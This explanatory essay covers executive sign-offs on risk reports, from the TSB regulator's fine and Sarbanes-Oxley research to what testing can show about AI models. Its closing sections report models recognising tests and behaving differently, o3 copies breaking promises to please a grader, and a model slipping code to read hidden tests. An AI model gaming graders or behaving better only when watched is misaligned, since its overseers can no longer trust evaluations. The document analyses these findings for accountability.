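Before the move, each of TSB's senior executives signed an attestation that their department was ready. The wording was identical for everyone except Abarca, whose attestation, dated April 17, had an extra paragraph about SABIS. It stated that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed to him that it would have done what its contracts required. It ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

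The confirmation was a letter that SABIS had sent 12 days earlier. In it, SABIS reported that some tests remained but added, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern." On April 4, SABIS had asked its four most critical subcontractors for confirmations. Three replied by the next day, and the fourth replied on April 10. All but one of the replies were subject to outstanding tasks or tests. TSB received only SABIS's account of the replies at the time.

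Abarca knew that work remained unfinished when SABIS wrote its letter. The remaining tests ended on April 17, the day he signed, but he did not ask SABIS for an updated letter. He also did not check whether SABIS had looked critically at what its subcontractors told it. The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the move. It included his paragraph but not the letter, so the directors could not see how tentative the letter was.

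Abarca had other reasons to press harder. TSB had moved a few services to the new platform early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had trouble with each. An October 2017 report that Abarca helped write found that some of these faults came from errors that testing had missed. The same month, the bank's chief risk officer warned the board that TSB still could not understand its exposure to SABIS's subcontractors. By February 2018, SABIS had acknowledged a gap in how it controlled the subcontractors. TSB also could not easily go back, because its old platform would be unavailable soon after the move.

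The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that Abarca had been "over-reliant" on the letter, and that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It did not find that he had been dishonest, or that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his previous year's income of £777,357, then cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. He believed SABIS, and nothing in the regulator's account suggests otherwise, so he would have committed no offence under the Sarbanes-Oxley test.

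The notice distinguishes fairly precisely between good and bad reliance. The regulator objected that the supplier's letter was largely a forecast, that it was out of date by the time Abarca used it, that parts of it were second-hand, and that he had evidence of the supplier's recent failures. It did not object to his using a supplier's assurance as such. A short email on April 17 asking SABIS to confirm that the tests had finished and to send the subcontractors' letters would have dealt with some of these objections, but the regulator also faulted him for never formally reassessing whether SABIS was capable of the job.

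Most of the regulator's criticisms of Abarca do not depend on hindsight, because they concern things he could have known on the day from a letter he had already received. It is still fair to worry about hindsight, since nobody would have examined his paragraph if the platform had worked. He had supported an earlier postponement, consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the project, and two other groups inside the bank had given their own opinions on whether to proceed.

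### When an expert has vouched for it

US law has a more detailed version of the same idea for companies selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, directors and the executives who sign the offering document can be liable to investors for serious errors in it. If the error is in a part that rests on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, a signer who isn't the expert has a defence if they can show that they did not believe the part was false and had no reasonable ground to. For any other part, the signer must have made a reasonable investigation.

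In the leading case, *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a New York court applied this to a builder of bowling alleys that had raised money with a misleading document. Outside directors could rely on the accounts that the auditors had certified. But they had accepted management's word for the rest without checking it, and the court held that this did not count as an investigation.

An executive who signs an AI risk assessment would like to be in the first position, with an expert to rely on, but it is hard to say who that expert would be. Auditors are licensed and have a legal duty to be independent of the company. People who test AI models may know much more about them than the executive does, but no established body certifies their competence. An executive who relied on such a tester would probably have to explain the choice of tester and tests, and whether the tester had seen the right version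 of the model. That looks more like BarChris's second category than its first.

### What UK regulators expect for AI

Britain has no senior manager role specifically for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, considers AI covered by existing roles. The executive in charge of operations is responsible for the firm's technology, the chief risk officer for its risk controls, and the head of each business for how that business uses AI. The PRA expects more from large banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Since May 2024, it has expected each of them to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing the risks of its models, including AI models.

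The House of Commons Treasury Committee was not satisfied that this was clear enough. In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, it criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the government for a "wait-and-see" approach. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, who in a firm is accountable when AI harms customers, and what level of assurance senior managers should have. The FCA had said it did not plan rules specific to AI and would rely on the existing regime. Later in January, the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI may change retail financial services over the longer term.

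The committee was right to ask about the level of assurance. "Reasonable steps" is a flexible standard, which suits a technology that changes quickly, but a manager deciding whether to approve a customer-service chatbot can't tell whether the regulator will later consider 500 test conversations enough. The flexibility also gives managers some protection. A regulator can hardly fault someone for not knowing what nobody could have found out, so a manager who can't get an explanation of how the model works internally could still point to thorough tests, a limited launch, close monitoring and a way to switch the chatbot off.

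If nobody can explain how the chatbot reaches its answers, a regulator might decide that using it at all for, say, customers in debt was unreasonable. The TSB case doesn't settle this, because the regulator criticized how Abarca checked his supplier, not the decision to build a new platform.

The case applies almost directly to suppliers, though. A bank might buy its chatbot from a software vendor, which builds it on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The bank usually has no contract with the developer, just as TSB had few with SABIS's subcontractors. Suppose the vendor writes in March that the developer is confident in its new model and that the remaining safety tests "should raise no concerns." If the bank's operations chief relies on that letter to sign in April that the chatbot is ready, they will have repeated Abarca's mistake. They would need the developer's actual test results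 for the version the bank is about to use, or at least a convincing explanation of why the vendor was in a position to judge them.

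## Does personal liability make signers more careful?

California's privacy agency expects the threat of perjury to deter false filings, and most rules that require executives to sign rest on a similar hope. Almost all the evidence on whether this works comes from financial reporting. Investors sometimes learn something from an executive's oath, and US companies reported their profits more cautiously after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the act also introduced new audits and controls, and nobody has cleanly measured the separate effect of the signature.

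### The sworn statements of 2002

The SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* of June 27, 2002, required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their company's recent reports were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. The SEC issued the order two days after WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, and estimated that a response would take about 25 hours on average.

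Most of the companies (691) had to file by August 14. Of these, 16 did not certify their reports as the order prescribed, according to the SEC (2002). The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, declared the exercise a success.

The order was useful to economists because executives were swearing to reports that investors had already seen. If a company's shares jumped when its executives swore, the oath was a plausible reason. Researchers looked for "abnormal returns," meaning price changes beyond what a share's usual relationship to the market would predict.

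Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied 688 companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* and called certification a "non-event" for both those that certified and those that did not. Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, quotes Haslem's explanation that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad." That is plausible, since the companies that failed to certify were bankrupt or had well-publicized accounting problems.

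### Why bank shares rose

Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 banking companies covered by the same order and found that their stock gained 0.85% to 1% in response to CEOs certifying past accounts. For a bank worth $10 billion, that is a gain of up to $100 million.

Hirtle's explanation is that outsiders find banks harder to judge than most companies. An investor can't easily tell whether a bank's business loans will be repaid, so an executive's oath may remove more doubt at a bank than elsewhere. The gains were indeed larger at banks with more business loans, and at banks whose debt the two main rating agencies rated differently.

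On the days when banks certified, their shares rose by only 0.2% to 0.3% on average, which could have been chance. But the first two banks certified on July 31, and the shares of banks that had not yet done so also rose that day. Hirtle reasoned that investors had started to expect the rest to certify, and added each bank's gain on July 31 to its gain on its own certification day.

Much of the total therefore depends on one day, when other good news might have lifted bank shares. Hirtle checked for this by looking at the 25 next-largest banking companies, which the order did not cover, and found no unusual gain. These companies were much smaller than the average bank in the main group, but the smaller banks in that group did gain, so the check is fairly reassuring.

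The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. If 40 of 688 companies gained 1% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.06%, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

Other researchers disagreed with the "non-event" verdict more directly. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns on average for companies whose executives certified, which is consistent with an oath making a company's disclosures more credible. Griffin (2003), in a letter to the SEC enclosing a study with David Lont, reported that share prices moved more than usual around certification, in either direction. He attributed the movement to uncertainty about what certification would cost, so it is weak evidence that the signatures reassured investors. Griffin and Lont also objected that Bhattacharya and colleagues had not allowed for earnings announcements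 on some of the same dates, and had included the days around certification in their benchmark for normal movement, which would make an effect harder to detect.

Share prices are an indirect measure of care, because they show what investors believed about accounts already written. There is a little evidence about what executives did before they signed. CNN/Money (2002) reported that AOL Time Warner, its parent company, disclosed three doubtful transactions worth about $49 million when its executives certified its accounts. Regulators were already investigating the company, so the transactions might have come to light anyway. Executives at TruServe, a hardware cooperative, said they could not certify past results because of poor inventory controls, but CNN/Money noted that the company had already reported the problem.

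### More cautious accounts

Accountants call reporting conservative when companies recognize bad news sooner than good news. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies reported more conservatively after the act and the certification requirement were in place.

Critics later showed that the usual measure of conservatism can indicate it where there is none. In *Understanding how the effects of conditional conservatism measurement bias vary* (2017), Harakeh, Lee and Walker therefore repeated the test with a measure less prone to this error. Using 5,622 annual results from before the act and 5,622 from after it, they compared how widely profits varied among companies with bad news and companies with good news. The ratio rose from 1.16 before the act to 1.34 after it, supporting the original finding.

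Conservative accounts are not necessarily more accurate, though. Suppose a finance chief expects customers to leave $20 million of bills unpaid but sets aside $30 million. The executive is unlikely to be prosecuted, but the reported profit is $10 million too low. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, points out that more conservative reporting could be consistent with more manipulation of earnings. An executive who fears blame for overstating profits has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to understate them.

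*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved. Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, rose sharply after 2002 and then fell just as sharply, and on average they became less serious. Managers also used accounting estimates less to adjust their profits. Some seem to have switched to changing the business itself, for example by cutting optional spending to meet a profit target. An executive can truthfully certify the resulting accounts even if the cut was unwise.

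Cunningham instead reads the restatements as a sign that the act has not materially reduced errors. This is hard to settle by counting restatements, because they increase both when companies make more mistakes and when auditors get better at finding them.

### The auditors who arrived with the signature

Sarbanes-Oxley required executives to sign certifications of their companies' financial reports, created a new regulator for auditors, and required outside audits of companies' internal controls. The SEC also received a much larger budget. These changes affected nearly every large public company at about the same time, so there was no comparable group of companies without them.

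The economist Peter Iliev made the best-designed comparison that Coates and Srinivasan describe, using an exemption for small companies. From 2004, companies with publicly held shares worth just over $75 million had to have their controls audited, and those just under did not. The companies over the line reported more conservatively, and the requirement raised their audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company. But executives on both sides of the line had to sign, so the comparison measures the effect of the control audits on small companies, not the effect of signing.

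Other findings also suggest that auditors contributed to the improvement. Auditors were the first to detect 6% of corporate frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 24% afterwards. Coates and Srinivasan write that executives' certifications "seem to have helped as well," but they consider the research on what caused the improvement weak.

In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among companies exempt from the control audit, 73% reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of those that had the audit. Executives at both kinds of company had to certify their accounts, so certification did not make up for the missing audit. But the sample was not representative, and exempt companies tend to be smaller.

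A proposed SEC rule could produce better evidence. The Center for Audit Quality, a trade group for auditors, cites an SEC estimate that the rule would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need a control audit. If the SEC adopts it, researchers could observe what happens at thousands of companies when executives still sign but auditors no longer check the controls.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies that certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. This doesn't isolate the effect of signing, because executives with honest accounts have the least to fear from it and would be the first to volunteer. The result suggests that willingness to sign is evidence of honest accounts. A law that makes everyone sign removes most of that evidence, except where an executive refuses.

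### Signing at the top of the form

For several years there seemed to be much better evidence that signing changes behavior. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported three experiments in which people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in.

In the first experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Of those who signed at the bottom of the form, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Another experiment used 13,488 car insurance policies. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the end, and so seemed more honest, because higher mileage can raise the premium. Government agencies began to move the signature line to the top of their forms.

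In 2020 the same five researchers, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported that they could not reproduce the benefit of signing first, either in five variations with 4,559 people or in a subsequent close repeat of the first experiment with 1,235. They also published the insurance data. In August 2021 the blog *Data Colada* showed that these data could not be genuine. For example, about as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

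The failure is weaker evidence about executives than it might seem. The experiments mainly tested where people sign, with little at stake, and participants were reporting facts about themselves that they already knew, so they had to decide whether to tell the truth. An executive signing an AI risk assessment usually doesn't know the truth and has to decide how hard to look for it. Still, designers of attestation forms should not expect much from moving the signature line.

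### Pilots who felt accountable

In a 1996 experiment closer to the executive's position, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students and airline pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. People can trust such aids so much that they stop checking their other instruments, which the researchers called automation bias. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

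This finding comes from comparing people who felt accountable with people who did not, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. In a more detailed 1998 paper on the pilot experiment, the group reported that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had made no significant difference. The results varied with whether the pilots felt accountable.

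If executives are like those pilots, a perjury clause that they skim before signing won't make them much more careful. Asking them how they checked seems more promising, because the pilots who did better felt responsible for how they used the automation as well as for the result. SB 1047 would have come close to this by requiring the signer to describe how they had verified compliance.

### The case for putting an executive at risk

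The argument for personal liability doesn't depend on executives being frightened into honesty. Much of it concerns the people who work for them.

In the earlier example, the developer released a retrained model with test results from the previous version. A chief technology officer who was personally liable for the report would have a reason to ask which version the testers had used, and the engineers, expecting the question, would have a reason to check first. Information that had stayed with two teams would then reach someone who could delay the release.

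Liability could also strengthen the position of safety staff. A head of safety who wants two more weeks of testing is usually arguing against a release date that is worth a lot of money. If the chief executive needs that person's sub-certification, a refusal is hard to ignore, and it gives the chief executive written notice that something may be wrong. Under a law that punishes knowingly false statements, an executive who signs anyway is in a much worse position than one who never heard the objection. The head of safety might therefore get the two weeks without a court case. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in financial reporting, but the idea fits the bank regulators' view that people who challenge a model need enough standing to get it changed.

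*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, argues that AI companies report on their own models' abilities and safety without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation, conditions similar to those behind the accounting scandals. It proposes four measures from the 2002 act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It also proposes two rules with no equivalent in financial regulation. Companies would have to disclose design features that make a system seem human, and they could not shift responsibility onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

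The comparison with accounting holds for incentives, since in both cases the company writing the reports profits when they are favorable. It is weaker for verification. US public companies had needed outside audits since the 1930s, although the preprint lists a lack of external verification requirements among the conditions behind the accounting failures. Enron's auditor also earned large consulting fees from it. Sarbanes-Oxley repaired an existing system of audits, with established accounting standards and a licensed profession. For AI, most of that system would have to be built first, or executives would have very little to base their certifications on.

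Proposing all four parts together is still sensible, because the accounting studies give some reason to expect benefits from the package but almost no reason to expect them from certification alone.

### What could go wrong

Critics expect liability to make executives collect forms that would look good in court, the kind of defensive paperwork Cunningham sees in financial reporting. Some also worry that frightened executives will avoid worthwhile risks. William Donaldson, Pitt's successor at the SEC, complained in 2003 of a "huge preoccupation with the dangers and risks of making the slightest mistake."

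The evidence that personal liability discourages risk-taking is weaker than critics suggest. Coates and Srinivasan describe studies in which US companies cut investment after 2002 compared with British and Canadian ones. But small companies exempt from the control audits also cut investment, and the decline had started by 1999. Signing itself takes little time, if the SEC's estimate of 25 hours is roughly right, and most of the measured cost came from testing and auditing controls. Asking signers specific questions would also help, as it does in sub-certifications, because an executive can hardly name the three further tests they would most like to have seen without thinking about the model.

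A more serious objection is that the blame may fall on someone who had no control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A chief privacy officer who signs for a model that another department bought and a vendor can change overnight could easily end up in that position.

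The remedy is to choose a signer who can stop the system from being used, which California's privacy rule doesn't require. If only the chief executive can delay a release, the chief executive should sign. A fair law would judge signers on how well they checked the assessment and would not hold them liable for harms that nobody at the company could have prevented.

Liability may also discourage people from writing down their doubts. If a crime depends on what the executive knew, a worried email from an engineer is potential evidence, so the executive may encourage staff to phone instead. This could make a company less safe than before anyone had to sign, because the next engineer won't find the warning in the files.

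Lawmakers can reduce this danger by penalizing executives who fail to ask, as Britain does with senior managers, so that ignorance no longer protects them. They can also let executives explain a shortfall instead of certifying, as New York does for cybersecurity and the SEC did in 2002. A developer might similarly state that it had tested a model's safeguards in English and Chinese but not in Hindi. But few companies will volunteer such gaps if regulators treat them as harshly as concealed ones.

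Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to cover their executives' legal costs and many settlements. Baker McKenzie suggests that businesses facing California's privacy rules consider updating their policies and confirm that they cover whoever submits the filings, so that good-faith errors don't ruin that person. An executive who knows that an insurer will pay has less reason to review the test results carefully.

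After Sarbanes-Oxley, insurers evidently expected to pay out more in claims. In a small sample of companies that Coates and Srinivasan cite, the median premium for directors' and officers' insurance rose by more than 150% between 2001 and 2004. Insurers probably overestimated the risk, since securities lawsuits soon returned to their earlier level. In principle, an insurer could restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging careless companies more, but it would need to know how executives check what they sign, which is hard to see from outside.

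Insurance reduces a signer's exposure to liability but does not remove it. It cannot keep a signer out of prison, and policies generally exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also forbids firms to insure against its fines or to pay fines it imposes on their employees. Some cover is probably still useful, because without it the people best able to judge an AI system might refuse to sign its risk assessment, and companies would have to find less careful signers.

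### From accounts to models

Hirtle found that investors learned most from signatures at the banks they found hardest to understand. One could argue that an executive's signature on an AI model should be even more informative, because AI models are harder to understand than banks.

Banks and AI models are hard to understand in different ways. A bank's loans were opaque to investors, but the bank's own staff had the borrowers' files, so its chief executive could find out things that outsiders could not and vouch for them. Some facts about AI are like this. The developer knows which tests it ran, which ones the model failed and whether it changed the model afterwards, and outsiders often don't. Requiring an executive to sign under threat of a penalty could bring those facts out. But if the developer's own researchers can't tell whether a model would behave dangerously in some untested situation,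 the executive has no private knowledge to pass on, however heavy the penalty.

The effect on caution may carry over better to AI. An executive who is liable for understating risk will probably lean toward overstating it, as finance chiefs seem to have done with losses. That could be the right way to err for a model that might help someone build a weapon. But if every model came with the same long list of conceivable dangers, readers would soon stop distinguishing between them.

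It will also be harder to learn whether liability is working. Researchers could study Sarbanes-Oxley because public companies have share prices, publish comparable accounts every quarter and must announce serious corrections. Many AI developers are private, and California's privacy filings will contain mostly counts. A regulator could require companies to report every correction to a signed risk assessment, with the date and the reason. Without a requirement like this, a fall in reported problems after executives start signing could mean either that they have become more careful or that their staff have stopped recording problems.

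## What can a signer learn about a model whose workings are only partly understood?

A signer can estimate fairly accurately how often a model fails at tasks like those in its tests. It is much harder to predict how the model will behave in untested situations, or to show that it lacks a dangerous ability. In 2026 researchers got a good deal better at reading what happens inside models, but their methods still work better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

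### What 300 clean tests support

Suppose a bank is about to launch a customer-service chatbot built on a general-purpose model, and the bank's operations chief has to sign a statement that the chatbot is safe for customers in debt. Testers hold 300 conversations with it and see no harmful advice, such as a suggestion to cover a mortgage payment with a payday loan.

Even after 300 clean tests, the chatbot may sometimes give harmful advice. If it did so in one conversation out of 1,000, there would be a 74% chance that all 300 tests were clean. If it did so in one out of 100, the chance would be only about 5%, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A higher rate would make 300 clean tests unlikely, but a lower one remains possible. For any large number of clean tests, the bound is about three divided by that number.

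A bound of 1% can still allow a lot of harm when many people use the system:

| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Supporting a claim of one failure in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Running them may be affordable, but someone also has to judge whether each answer was harmful. At a minute per answer, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The bank could use another model to judge the answers, but that model would also make mistakes. If it missed half of the harmful answers, the true bound would be twice as high. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, staff would have to read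 3,000 false alarms.

One failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the bank then fixed the fault, it couldn't report the other 299 tests as clean results for the fixed chatbot, because it ran them before the fix.

### When the tests differ from real use

The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the conversations the chatbot will have. Before launch, there are no real conversations to draw from, so testers have to guess what customers will say.

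Suppose all 300 tests were in English. If a fifth of customers write in Hindi, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in one of every ten Hindi conversations, it will fail in 20,000 of every million conversations. That is twice the supposed upper bound, and no number of English tests would reveal it. Tests can also miss failures that affect small groups, even when those groups are included. If only three of the 300 test conversations involved a recently bereaved customer, three clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% for recently bereaved customers.

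Tests may also be less independent than they look. If the testers wrote three scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, the result is closer to three independent tests than 300. Rewording is still worth doing because small changes can greatly affect how a model responds. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording.

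People who want the chatbot to misbehave will choose their words deliberately. Random testing might find a particular fault once in ten million conversations, but the fault could occur hundreds of times a day after someone posts the triggering wording online.

As with the lender's credit model, the results also apply only to the version the bank tested. If the vendor updates the underlying model, the 300 tests can't show that the new version is much like the old one.

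### A certificate for failure rates

Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose turning this kind of testing into a formal certificate. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then sample the model's behavior within that range and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The model would pass only if that bound was no higher than the authority's limit. Testers would need the confidence scores the model gives to its possible answers, but not its parameters.

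This division of labor would suit a signer. The executive would state that the model had passed a published test, and the authority would already have decided how much risk was acceptable, as governments do when they set speed limits. But Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for AI.

The sampling uses a normal curve to estimate how often rare failures occur from a small number of tests. Suppose the software in a car's emergency-braking camera, the researchers' example, correctly labels a photo as a pedestrian. Testers add random glare or noise to make, say, 1,000 variations of the photo, and record the software's confidence in its best wrong answer for each. If those scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.50, which might count as a failure, is six standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, scores that high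 occur about once in a billion. Testers can therefore estimate the failure rate from 1,000 variations even if none of them fails, whereas estimating it by counting failures would take billions of tests.

Levy and Perl check that the scores follow a normal curve, and rescale them to fit if they don't. But 1,000 samples rarely extend much beyond three standard deviations, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and so certify an unsafe system.

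In an earlier validation they describe, the method came within 1% of the exact answer on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and took under 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours. Those networks have only about 300 neurons, the small computing units that make up a model.

The method then averages over many photos and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. For the braking system, Levy and Perl adopt an aviation target of one failure in a billion operating hours. They note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the number. At 99% confidence, shrinking the margin to one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10^18 photos, or roughly 73,000 years of testing at a million photos a second. Shrinking it to 1% at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 photos, which is practical. The certificate therefore looks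 plausible for modest claims, but not for the extreme reliability that inspired it. Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

A certificate also wouldn't cover deliberate attacks, unfairness or inputs outside the agreed range, and a material update would require a new one. Language models are a poor fit, because their scores often don't follow a normal curve when testers introduce typing errors. In one check the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That error is small compared with a failure rate of 5%, but it amounts to 1,700 failures in a million.

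### How much more a lender can check

Levy and Perl report that their method works more reliably on image classifiers and on models with structured inputs. The lender's credit model from earlier sections has structured inputs, since it takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns a score. Whether or not it has a certificate, this makes it far easier to check than a chatbot.

If the model is a simple scorecard that sorts each of 12 facts about an applicant into five bands, there are 5^12, or about 244 million, possible combinations. A computer can score all of them. The lender could then state as a fact, with no confidence level attached, that a higher income never lowers anyone's score.

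If a lender's neural network accepts exact incomes and dates, there are too many possible applicants to list. Researchers can prove properties of very small networks, but Levy and Perl say the methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. The lender can still rescore all 50,000 of last year's applications, changing only the length of each applicant's employment gap, and learn exactly how many decisions would have been different. This count has no sampling error because it covers every application the lender received that year, but next year's applicants may not resemble last year's.

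A replay can miss indirect discrimination. Even if the model never receives an applicant's sex, it may use other facts that correlate with it, so the lender also has to compare approval rates between men and women.

A signer can also ask for facts instead of ratings. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, complain that companies rely on subjective scores for the likelihood and impact of each risk, and that translating the results for executives adds more subjectivity. They suggest 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how many people a failure would affect. An executive can have someone verify those answers, which makes them more useful than a rating of "medium", although adding up the 64 factors doesn't produce a probability of harm.

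A general-purpose model remains general-purpose even when a company uses it for a single task. If the lender gave each application to a large language model and allowed it to answer only "approve" or "refuse," the lender could replay old applications as before. If applicants could also attach a letter, the possible inputs would be endless again, and a letter might contain instructions that the model follows.

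### When a model recognizes a test

General-purpose models can often detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more tests doesn't help, because even a million clean results would only put an upper bound on its failure rate in tests.

Developers publish system cards with new models to report on their tests. In October 2025 Anthropic left some results out of the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests had given the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder and frame someone for financial crimes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model had shown many clear signs of recognizing the tests in all three scenarios. Because the tests were variations on those scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had often recognized them without saying so. The company did not trust the results to show what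 the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

Later models recognize tests more often. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far had "only modest behavioral effects." For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company read the model's internal activity during an automated audit of its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

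The choice in question might have been harmless, or the model might have made it anyway. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, recognizing the test changed the model's behavior. The criticism is fair, because the audit understates the risk if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and readers of the system card need this information to decide how much to discount the results.

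The bank can partly avoid the problem by launching its chatbot to 1% of customers and reviewing their real conversations. These are probably the best evidence it can get about ordinary failures, though some customers may receive harmful advice before anyone notices. A limited launch is a much worse way to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

### Models that learn to please the grader

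Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically, so a signer can't tell from a good score which kind the developers have trained.

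*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is guided by what its grader rewards or by what its developer values. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

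Copies of the late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. A model trying to do what OpenAI's leaders wanted would have shown the opposite pattern. For the early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the tendency to follow the grader seems to have grown during training.

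The researchers invented thousands of documents to change what the models believed about the grader's preference without making it look like a test. When they stated the preference in the prompt instead, some models treated it as a trap and gave the answer they expected evaluators to favor.

These were unfinished versions of an older model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they studied, but the implication for a signer is still serious. One copy of the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, which would look good in a risk assessment, but another copy, identical except for its belief about the grader, kept it 13% of the time. The signer would need to know why the model was honest and can't learn that from the score. More safety training may not solve the problem, since it might only teach the model what graders reward in the situations the training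 covers.

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model slipped code into its draft answers to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it is taking a test or grader into account. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

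### Abilities that testers fail to find

If testers get a model to produce workable instructions for a biological weapon, they know it has that ability. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the way to bring it out.

A signer learns more from a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability when the testers are good at finding such abilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and its testers would find the ability 60% of the time if it were there. If they don't find it, the chance falls only to about 15%. If they would have found it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. The testers could write "we were unable to elicit this ability" in either case, so the signer has to ask how often they find an ability that is there.

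A test can understate a model's ability if the tools around the model are poor. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which participants had 16 hours to work on a difficult biology problem with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report, with this model or earlier ones, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That is reassuring, but the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the software around the model. A better-equipped team might have done better with the same model.

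Safeguards can hide an ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. If testers get nothing dangerous from Fable, they learn that its protections held up against them, but very little about what the model could do if someone stole it or got around the protections.

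Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, which is called unlearning. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that most of the unlearning methods tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model treated this way could fail every question in a standard test, and someone who knew how might still recover the answers.

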